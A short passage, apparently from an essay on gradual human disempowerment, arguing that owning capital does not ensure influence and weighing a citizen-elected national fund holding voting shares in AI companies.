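Income from capital does not guarantee influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Public shareholders own most of Meta, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. If a national fund held voting shares in AI companies, it could help replace their directors, though whoever controlled the fund would also have great power. Letting citizens elect the fund's managers, separately from the government, would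 reduce that danger for as long as citizens' votes still counted.
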